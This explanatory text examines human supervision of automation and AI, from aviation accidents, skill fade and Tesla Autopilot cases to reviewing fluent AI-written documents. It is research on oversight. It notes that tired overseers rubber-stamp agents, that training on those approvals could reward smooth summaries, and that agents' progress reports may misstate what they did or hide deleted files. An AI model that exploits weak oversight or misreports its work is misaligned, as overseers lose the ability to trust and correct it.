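| Decide | Choose a response | Only unusual cases reach the person, who has seldom handled one |
| Act | Carry out the response in time | The person is out of practice, and the process may be close to its limits |
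| Hand back | Return control once it is safe | The person may not know what the automation will do when it resumes |

Suppose a tank develops a slow leak, and an automatic controller keeps the level steady by opening the inlet valve wider. The gauge reads normal until the valve is fully open, and then the level drops quickly. The operator has to deal with the leak at its worst, without having seen it develop.

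### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but leave those operators to do whatever the designers could not automate. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation therefore leaves operators with the rare, difficult cases while depriving them of the practice and knowledge needed to handle those cases.

Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long time only watching, an experienced operator may control the process like a novice. If the process then starts to swing, the operator cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault or their own clumsy correction. They also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

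Operators also need to know how the plant behaves in general, and they learn this mainly by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have.

An operator has to know what the plant is doing now, as well as how it works in general. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly from automation does not have that time.

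Checking the computer's decisions is difficult even when nothing has failed. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the operator cannot check each decision in real time and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

Bainbridge's advice depends on how much time a failure allows. If stopping the plant is simple and cheap, it should shut down automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, the response also has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response is possible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. With slower failures, well-rehearsed manual responses can buy the operator time to think. The most successful automation may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice. (The later discussion of improving checks covers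 practice schedules.)

The paper supports its argument with a handful of studies but does not test it, and some of those studies are more favorable to automation. In one, pilots planned more during aircraft emergencies when they used an autopilot, probably because they did not have to fly at the same time.

### Losing track of the process

Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. A driver sees brake lights, realizes the traffic is stopping, and expects to have to brake. Someone who has been watching the automation drive may still see the brake lights but take longer to realize what they mean.

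In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris used a navigation task to test how people take over when automation fails. People made decisions with an expert system, a program that uses stored knowledge to recommend or make choices. The experimenters varied how much control the system had, and when it failed, people had to continue without it. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Full automation mainly reduced people's understanding of the situation, not their perception of it, and people who kept some control over the decisions lost less awareness.

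Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person who is given a route can read the same information as someone who has to choose one, but doesn't have to compare the options or work out what the information implies. The experiment measured a delay in a short laboratory task, so it is evidence that people lose track of a process, but not that they lose skills over months or years.

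*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* uses the term "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity" for the loss of situation awareness and manual skill together. The two losses need different remedies. A skilled operator who has lost track of what the system is doing may need only a good display and a few minutes, but an operator who has lost the manual skill needs practice before the automation fails.

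A supervisor also has to know what the automation is doing. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg as a possible example of confusion about this. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to enter a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

### How long drivers take

Much of the research on takeover times comes from automated driving. In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in a meta-analysis. The average takeover time was just under three seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from less than one second to almost twenty. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or looking at another task. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practiced a takeover in the experiment, and when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration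 instead of only a visual signal.

These times mostly measure how soon a driver starts to respond, for example by braking or steering. Driving properly again takes longer. Schwarz, in a paper on automated driving, cites data suggesting that after a highly automated stretch, drivers may need about 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 seconds to drive steadily. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels more than a quarter of a mile in 15 seconds and more than three-quarters of a mile in 40.

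If the average driver takes three seconds to respond, drivers need more than three seconds' warning. Many are slower than average, and a driver who has grabbed the wheel may not yet know which way to steer. Drivers on a real road may also be slower than participants in an experiment, who tend to expect that something will happen.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, published its final report in 2012, after search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

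The plane was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

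The copilot who was flying took over at once, saying "I have the controls." The plane was rolling to the right. He steered left but also pulled the nose up, and the stall warning sounded briefly. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said they had lost the speed readings. So they had noticed the problem, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure.

The plane was now climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute and losing speed. The second copilot read out messages from a screen that showed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but not their cause. He then noticed the climb and several times asked the pilot flying to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

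At 2:10:51, 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began sounding continuously. Lowering the nose would have brought the plane back within its limits. The pilot flying instead applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The speed displays soon agreed again, but the plane rose to about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the plane was still stalled. The warning depended on readings of the wings' angle to the airflow, which the computers treated as invalid because the measured airspeed was so low. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which silenced it. Nobody in the cockpit had identified the stall when the plane hit the water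 at 2:14:28.

The crew noticed a problem and took control within seconds, but did not understand what was happening. The BEA gives several reasons. The disconnection surprised the pilots, another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, and the pilot flying may have thought that the plane was going too fast. The flight director, which shows pilots how to steer, may also have misled him. Its guidance disappeared and reappeared several times, and at one point directed him to raise the nose.

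The flight director also illustrates a problem with handing control back. Its guidance returned automatically, whereas the autopilot could resume only if a pilot pressed a button. A pilot could easily assume that the guidance was reliable again because it had returned. The BEA questioned whether it should return without the crew asking for it.

The investigators also compared the Air France 447 accident with seventeen similar events. Crews in those events rarely called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation. Crews therefore often failed to recognize the problem, but this did not usually lead to disaster. On Air France 447, however, the pilot's inputs took the plane far from its flight path.

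The crew noticed the disconnection immediately, so the accident is poor evidence of complacency. It is also poor evidence that the pilots had lost a skill, because neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. Automation did almost all the flying there, which may have kept them from acquiring the skill. We cannot use one accident to separate this effect from those of the warning's design, the pilots' poor communication and the captain's absence, or to estimate how many accidents autopilots prevent. But it shows that taking over quickly is not enough, and that automation makes taking over harder if it stops without indicating why.

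### Which flying skills fade

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months, and tested them again. Their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls held up well, but their memory for procedures and their other mental skills deteriorated significantly.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in working airline pilots. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with different amounts of automation. Only two said they at least sometimes practiced flying with both the autopilot and the flight director off, but most still controlled the plane well. During one busy phase, they strayed from the assigned speed more often with the flight director (38 percent of assignments) than without it (6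 percent), so removing automation did not always make their flying worse.

The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Almost all could tune in to a radio beacon and fly to it, but seven of the sixteen misjudged the point where they should abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. Only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error. They mostly remembered how to use the equipment, but struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next.

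Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the alerts. Nearly every pilot noticed something was wrong. But when the altimeter failed, five pilots did not check the working altimeters and left their assigned altitude. In another test, every airspeed indicator gave a false reading. Fifteen pilots eventually diagnosed the problem, but fifteen also came close enough to a stall to trigger the warning, half of them at least four times. Fourteen of the sixteen responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, unlike the pilot flying Air France 447.

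Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session had more stall warnings (a correlation of 0.76) and made more navigation errors (0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their mental skills by actively following what the automation does. This evidence is tentative because the study had only sixteen pilots, and pilots who find the work harder may also be more inclined to let their minds wander.

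The study did not include earlier tests of the same pilots, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. The conclusion that manual skills last also conflicts somewhat with *Flying the Needles* (2016), in which 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Their accuracy differed significantly between groups with different levels of practice. However, the groups were defined by rank (captain or first officer) as well as by short-haul or long-haul work, so practice was not the only difference between them.

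### Skill loss with AI tools

Medicine provides a more direct test of skill loss with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious areas on the video. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centers that introduced such a tool, and published the results in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025.

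Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after an AI tool was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the tool caused the difference, then in about one patient in seventeen, doctors working without it missed adenomas they would previously have found.

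The before-and-after comparison cannot establish that the AI tool caused the drop. The study had no similar group of doctors who never received the tool, so anything else that changed that winter might explain it. The centers did many more colonoscopies in the second period, which may have left doctors more rushed or brought in different patients. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than before the tool was introduced. Either the doctors had become worse in a way that AI did not make up for, or the patients or working conditions had changed.

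Even if the drop was real, it may not be a loss of skill. Experienced doctors are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. Doctors who are used to the tool's markings might search less thoroughly without them, and a reminder might correct that faster than retraining would. A stronger study would introduce the tool at randomly chosen hospitals, compare unassisted detection there with detection at hospitals without it over a longer period, and test whether any decline reversed after a period without AI.

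### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues more broadly that people need attention, judgment and knowledge of the task to oversee AI agents, and that extended use of AI weakens all three.

The evidence cited for this claim covers parts of it. It includes the colonoscopy study and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions. In another cited study, experienced developers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other developers have reported that approving an agent's steps is mind-numbing.

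None of these findings measures whether overseeing agents makes a person worse at it. The essay writers were using AI, not supervising an agent. Their lower brain connectivity may only mean that they were doing less work, not that they could no longer do it. The developers may have taken shortcuts because they had limited time, not because they had lost ability. To test the claim, researchers would have to plant known errors in agents' work, measure how many each person caught, and repeat the test after months of supervising agents. They would also need a comparison group who did the same work by hand.

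Mitchell and colleagues also infer that training could make the problem worse. Developers may treat people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals would reward smooth, confident summaries, which overseers would then scrutinize even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility. Fatigue alone could start it, even if no one had lost any skill.

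One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorize actions in the middle of a plan. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it is not evidence that adaptation will fail.

Another objection is that people don't need to keep obsolete skills. None of the pilots in Casner's study practiced navigating by radio beacon alone, and an airline might reasonably accept this if its planes have enough independent navigation computers. Shutting a plant down automatically, which Bainbridge advises when it is cheap and simple, also removes the need for some manual skills. If a company can stop an agent and wait for a repair, its staff may not need the skills to do the agent's work at short notice.

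The objection is weaker for skills that people also use to check the automation. Suppose the colonoscopy tool is out of service for 10 of every 1,000 examinations, and doctors' unassisted detection rate has fallen by 6 percentage points. During those outages, doctors would miss adenomas in less than one additional patient per 1,000 examined. But if doctors have also become worse at spotting what the tool misses, and assisted detection falls by 1 point, they would miss adenomas in about 10 more patients per 1,000. A hospital deciding whether to preserve the skill should therefore measure how well doctors perform both with and without the tool.

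## Using the pilot and autopilot comparison for AI output

Much of the research on supervising automation comes from aviation, so people who write about AI often compare its users to pilots. But pilots can supervise an autopilot largely because they have alarms, a colleague, regular training and a system whose limits are known. AI users who take from the comparison only the idea that someone should watch the system may feel safer than they are.

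### Who makes the comparison

Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human watches a system to prevent unintended harm; in work on autonomous weapons, the human authorizes consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human gives feedback that developers can use for training. The user of an AI agent now does all three, usually while trying to get their own work done.

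In *Requirements for Monitoring Inattention of the Responsible Human in an Autonomous Vehicle*, DiMatteo, Berry and Czarnecki (2020) apply the comparison to cars. They argue that aviation successfully handled a similar shift to automation, so carmakers might borrow its principles. But they reject "Autopilot" as a name for Tesla's driver assistance, because the system needs an attentive driver and the name invites inattention.

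Microsoft and GitHub call their AI assistants Copilot, which suggests that the assistant helps a person who stays in charge, whereas an autopilot flies while a person watches. In an airliner, though, the copilot is a qualified pilot who often does the flying and has a duty to challenge the captain's mistakes. When an AI assistant drafts a report and the user checks it, the assistant is doing the flying, and the user's job is closer to that of the pilot who monitors.

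Chatbot makers warn users that answers may contain mistakes and advise them to check anything important. Because the same warning appears under every answer, it can't help users tell which answers are wrong. Users are responsible for catching errors, as a pilot is, but they have no equivalent of the pilot's instruments. Mitchell and colleagues make much the same complaint, that guidelines and interfaces include instructions to audit and double-check but give users almost no means of doing so.

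### How pilots supervise an autopilot

Suppose an air traffic controller clears an airliner to descend from 9,000 to 5,000 feet. The pilot flying dials in 5,000 and says the number aloud. The second pilot, who is assigned to monitor, looks at the dial and confirms the number. The pilot flying then chooses how the autopilot should descend. A display shows the active mode, and one of the pilots reads out the change. At 6,000 feet, the monitoring pilot calls out that 1,000 feet remain. If the plane descends through 5,000 feet without leveling off, an alert sounds.

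These steps catch different errors. Confirming the number catches a slip of the hand, and reading out the mode may catch the kind of confusion investigators suspected at Strasbourg. The callout at 6,000 feet gets both pilots to look at the altimeter just before the autopilot has to level off.

The crew also knows the autopilot's operating range. The manuals give limits such as the lowest height at which pilots may use it and the strongest wind in which it may land the plane. Checklists guard against forgotten steps. If the approach is not stable by a set height, the crew must break it off and try again, under a rule that the airline wrote in advance, without time pressure. Airlines also send pilots to the simulator, usually at least once a year, to practice emergencies that most of them will never meet in flight.

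### How well pilots monitor

Pilots still miss things despite this support. DiMatteo and colleagues cite a US National Transportation Safety Board review in which inadequate attention played a major role in 31 of 37 serious airline accidents between 1978 and 1990. They connect this with the growth of automation. But a review of accidents can't show how often pilots monitor well, or whether crews with less automation paid closer attention.

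*Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014) examined what pilots think about while the automation flies. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 18 experienced pilots flew an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, using as much automation as they liked, and researchers periodically asked what they were thinking about. Pilots using more automation did not report more stray thoughts, and they thought more about the flight as a whole (The Christian Science Monitor, *Are commercial airliners too automated?*). Their minds wandered more when the flight was going smoothly and the automation needed nothing from them. The study does not show that automation itself led pilots to think more about the flight as a whole, because they may have chosen more automation when they had attention to spare.

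In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) studied pilots' routine monitoring. Other duties often interrupted the pilots, who then missed things they should have noticed. When nothing interrupted them, their minds wandered. They often saved daydreaming for moments when it would do little harm, but when no such moment came, they daydreamed anyway and missed things.

UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?* presents the results as a sign that people may be inherently bad at monitoring computers, and are unlikely to improve however carefully employers select or train them. The claim about inherent ability is plausible, but the claim about selection and training goes too far, because observing trained pilots does not show how much worse they would do without training.

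### How reviewing text and code differs from flying

Suppose a company uses an AI tool to draft a home boiler manual, and the draft gives the maximum pressure as 5 bar instead of 3. The reviewer's situation differs from a pilot's in almost every way.

| | Airliner on autopilot | AI-written text | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What signals an error | Alarms, instruments, the other pilot | Usually nothing | Crashes and failed tests, for some errors |
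| Time to respond | Seconds to minutes | Hours or days, until publication | Hours or days, until the code runs |
| Known limits | Tested and listed in manuals | Vary with topic and wording | Vary with language and project |
| Undoing a mistake | Nobody can pause the flight | Easy until people act on the text | Easy for the code, harder for lost or leaked data |
| Training | License, simulator practice, regular tests | Usually none in checking AI text | Training in programming, seldom in finding an AI tool's errors |

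The reviewer has plenty of time, but nothing alerts them to the wrong boiler pressure. It appears in a clear, grammatical sentence surrounded by correct ones, and no instrument checks it against the boiler. A reviewer who stays alert and steps in only when something looks wrong may therefore never step in. It would be better to list every figure that could get somebody hurt if it were wrong, and compare each with the engineers' test report, whether or not it looks suspicious. The reviewer can do this tomorrow, as long as it is done before customers have the printed manual.

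The reviewer also can't look up where the tool stops being reliable. It may give the right pressure for one boiler and the wrong pressure for the next, and an update may change which figures it gets wrong. Code is somewhat closer to flying because a failed test works like an alarm, but tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably catch an AI agent's errors by reviewing its output alone, so they must supervise it while it works. This is the strongest argument for the pilot comparison, because an agent can delete files before anybody reads its report. The argument applies much less to a draft, which has no effect until somebody uses it.

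### Driver assistance and a borrowed name

Tesla's Autopilot controls a car's speed and keeps it in its lane, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The driver is doing a monitoring pilot's job, but has no second pilot, may have had no training, and often has only a few seconds to react.

In May 2016 near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a semitrailer that was turning across its path. The Tesla's driver did not brake or steer, and he died. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot could not detect crossing traffic. The manual's instructions were to use it only on limited-access roads, but the driver could still switch it on elsewhere.

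In 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to over-reliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for so long.

The 25-second figure is not conclusive because, as the NTSB pointed out, touching the steering wheel is a poor measure of attention. A driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone, or watch the road with both hands in their lap. The investigators could not establish why this driver was inattentive. They inferred over-reliance from how he had used Autopilot throughout the trip, which is better evidence than his failure to react to the truck would be on its own.

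A second crash is better evidence of the name's effect on drivers. In January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck on a freeway in Culver City, California, injuring no one. The driver told investigators that the name "Autopilot" was inaccurate because the car did not fully drive itself. Yet the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 78 seconds in 29 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. He also called the system reliable, and months of uneventful commuting may have influenced him more than the name did.

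Waiting for an alarm would not have saved him. The vehicle ahead changed lanes three to four seconds before the crash, and Autopilot sped up because it no longer detected anything in front. The collision warning came half a second before impact, but drivers take almost three seconds on average to start responding to a takeover request.

In 2020, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that over-reliance on Autopilot and the system's design had led to three fatal crashes the agency had investigated (Electrek, 2020). The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* describes drivers as poor monitors of automation and notes that no performance standards exist for partial automation or driver-monitoring systems.

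Supervising a car can also leave people less ready to drive it. DiMatteo and colleagues describe an experiment in which 168 people spent half an hour in a driving simulator, either steering through gusts of wind on a curved road or supervising a car that drove itself. Everyone then drove by hand for four minutes, knowing that an emergency was coming. Those who had been supervising crashed more often.

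### The Florida verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. "I trusted the technology too much," McGee testified, as quoted in *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (Condon, 2025). He had believed the car would warn him and brake if it detected something in front of it.

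In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages.

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more features: a block on using Autopilot where the crash happened, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The first two would partly serve the purposes of a cockpit's operating limits and monitoring pilot. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla, replies in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that these features were not standard in 2019. It adds that McGee had overridden the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car of the time could have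 prevented the crash.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in its last update, on July 9.

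### How much does the name matter?

The plaintiffs' lawyers also attacked the name "Autopilot", pointing out that other carmakers use terms such as "driver assist" and "copilot" to discourage over-reliance. In December 2025, a California judge agreed that marketing the system as "Autopilot" misled customers and broke state law (Electrek, 2026). Two months later, Tesla agreed to change its feature names in the state, according to MotorBiscuit.

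Some evidence suggests that a system's name affects what people expect of it. In a survey of more than 2,000 drivers that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published in 2019, 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot". The share was a third or less for each of four other systems' names. But the survey measured opinions about names, not how people drive.

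The crashes and the verdict can't show how much the name matters. Jurors heard about the name along with the missing safeguards and Tesla's other marketing. That marketing included a 2016 video that told viewers the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Some crashes involving Autopilot may have little to do with trust. In one fatal crash in Texas, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

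A better name would probably help a little, but the driver in Culver City shows that it would not be enough. Likewise, calling an AI assistant Copilot correctly implies that the user is in charge, but it doesn't help the user find a wrong sentence.

### Managers, editors, auditors and control rooms

Sheridan took the term "supervisory control" from the way a manager gives instructions to staff, who work out the details and report back in summary. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders apply the idea to AI agents in Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans*. They draw on Anthropic's account of building a research tool from several agents, which worked better when each agent had a clear objective, a specified output and set boundaries. This advice is useful for open-ended work in which nobody can specify every step, though much of it comes from one company's experience with one product.

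The comparison with a manager is less helpful for deciding what to check. An engineer who can explain how a boiler works can probably also copy its pressure limit correctly, so a manager who trusts the explanation can reasonably trust the limit too. An AI tool, however, may write an excellent explanation and still get the limit wrong.

For the boiler manual, a reviewer is more like an editor than a pilot. Editors read a finished text in full and have time to check it. They can also ask a human author where a figure came from, but an AI tool may answer with a source that doesn't exist, so the reviewer has to find the test report independently. Editing suits a small number of documents in which a single error could be serious.

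If the company also has 5,000 AI-written product descriptions, nobody may have time to edit them all. An auditor would instead check a random sample against the original records. Suppose an auditor who catches 60 percent of errors finds three in a sample of 100 descriptions. The best estimate is then five errors per 100 descriptions, or 250 in all, but with such a small sample the total could plausibly be from about 50 to 700. An audit helps the company decide whether to use the batch but leaves nearly all the errors in place, so it suits large numbers of similar items in which no single error matters much.

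Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, prefers the comparison to a control room. A colleague at RISE can have seven agents running in parallel windows, without a good view of how one agent's work affects another's. Adomaitis wants displays that give an overview and show where a person is needed, as strategy games do. Adomaitis argues that an experienced project manager can sense that a project is going wrong without reading everything.

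That sense depends on feedback. Plant operators develop it by seeing what happens after they act, and their gauges measure the plant directly. But an agent's progress report may be wrong about what the agent did. The students who never learned whether their AI assistant had been right followed a consistently wrong assistant as readily as a good one. A control room for agents therefore needs independent measurements, such as test results or a bank balance.

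Adomaitis also describes a two-week experiment in which a group of agents built a large piece of software. The agents got stuck in loops when every intermediate result had to be perfect, and made progress once they could leave flaws to fix later. Leaving flaws for later is reasonable for software that people will test before release, but not for agents that send payments.

### Which cockpit lessons carry over

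The most useful lesson is to define where a tool may be used and to enforce those restrictions. After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that carmakers build such restrictions into the car instead of relying on drivers to follow the manual. The boiler company could similarly stop its AI tool from writing safety limits and have ordinary software copy them from the engineers' database.

Assigning a second person to monitor, as flight crews do, also works for AI output, as long as that person checks independently. Two-person crews that relied on the same aid missed as much as individuals did, and two reviewers who read the same AI summary may do no better than one, so the second reviewer should start from the test report instead of the summary.

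Callouts work on paper too. Instead of ticking a box marked "figures checked", a reviewer can write "maximum pressure 3 bar, test report, page 12", which is hard to do without looking. The company can also copy the rule about unstable approaches by deciding beforehand when to abandon a draft. For example, if two of the first ten figures are wrong, an engineer writes the section by hand. Regular practice at finding errors carries over as well. (The later discussion of improving checks covers how to arrange it.)

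Pilots' training in quick takeovers is of little use to somebody reviewing a document, who can put it aside. Reviewers also shouldn't try to copy long, unbroken vigilance, since pilots themselves can't sustain it and a reviewer can take a break at any time. Most importantly, a reviewer can't treat the absence of an alarm as a good sign. Silence in a cockpit is at least weak evidence that all is well, because engineers have built alarms for many known failures. Smooth writing in an AI-generated boiler manual gives no such assurance that the pressure it states is correct.

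## Reviewing fluent AI-generated answers and documents

A reviewer may find it hard to ignore the boiler manual's smooth writing, because a human engineer who writes a clear, complete page has usually spent time on it and knows the subject. A careless or ignorant writer tends to leave gaps and vague wording, which help an editor see where to check more closely.

AI tools easily produce polished text, whether or not the content is right. Suppose half of a firm's reports are sound, and human authors polish 80 percent of the sound ones but only 20 percent of the unsound ones. A polished report then has an 80 percent chance of being sound. If an AI tool polishes 99 percent of both kinds, that chance falls to 50 percent, the same as for any report from the firm, so the reviewer learns nothing from the polish.

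### Easy reading and belief

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily a person takes in information. People treat this ease as a sign of truth, often without noticing. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against the background. They judged the more readable statements true slightly more often. Repetition has a similar effect. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that people found false statements more believable if they had seen them before, even when they knew the correct answer.

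Making text harder to read does not seem to help. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues reported that people solved more trick puzzles when the puzzles appeared in a faint, hard-to-read font. Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled 17 such studies in 2015 and found no effect.

### Longer explanations, higher confidence

AI answers usually come with an explanation, which might help readers spot mistakes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each person saw 40 AI answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated, from the wording alone, how likely each was to be correct. In one set of experiments, the explanations varied in length. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest responses had about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence.

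People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a person rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest responses, where guessing would give 0.5.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and these probabilities were more informative than the models' explanations. On the same measure, the probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. People did better when the wording matched the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. But Steyvers and colleagues found this by selecting from responses they had already collected, not by testing a working product. They also used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version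 of GPT-4o, which are all much weaker than current models.

AI answers can make people more accurate and still leave them more overconfident. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 participants. Among those who saw a model's answer and its stated confidence, accuracy rose from 62 to 70 percent, but their own confidence rose from 69 to 85 percent. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked facts with AI help had an average confidence above 0.6 out of 1 even when they were wrong. Those who took longer were hardly more accurate (a correlation of 0.10), so time spent on a review is poor evidence of its quality.

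Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of explanations from that of sources. They gave 308 people hard factual questions with two possible answers, and prepared AI responses that were right half the time. Some responses contained only the answer, while others added an explanation, three links, or both. The first two columns of figures below are the experiment's results. The last two are calculated from them, assuming people would react to each response the same way if the AI were right more often.

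| Response included | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | People's accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | People's accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree more with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Links made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, so links alone gave the best results in the experiment. But with a tool that is right 90 percent of the time, an explanation with links would do best, because the gain on right answers would matter more.

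When answers came without explanations, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations also discouraged follow-up questions. After a wrong answer without an explanation, people said they would ask a follow-up question 65 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when the wrong answer came with an explanation.

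### Expressions of doubt, contradictions and links

Readers rely less on an AI tool's answer when it expresses doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96 percent of the time when it began "I am certain it's". Phrases between these extremes had less consistent effects. People relied on answers beginning "I'm fairly sure it's" 68 percent of the time and those beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" 52 percent of the time, although the two phrases mean much the same.

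*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), an earlier study by several of the researchers who ran the experiment on links, tested expressions of doubt in a more realistic setting. In it, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had produced in 2023, half of them wrong. People who saw plain answers agreed with the AI 81 percent of the time and got 64 percent of the questions right. Another group, for whom half of the answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", agreed 75 percent of the time and got 73 percent right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but" had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

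The researchers assigned the phrases at random, so the phrases did not show people which answers were wrong. People in the "I'm not sure" group were about as accurate when an answer lacked the phrase (74 percent) as when it included it (76 percent). The phrase seems to have made them warier of the tool in general. People with no AI, nearly all of whom searched the web, got 74 percent right and took less time. Because the tool was wrong half the time, this comparison is weak evidence about AI tools today.

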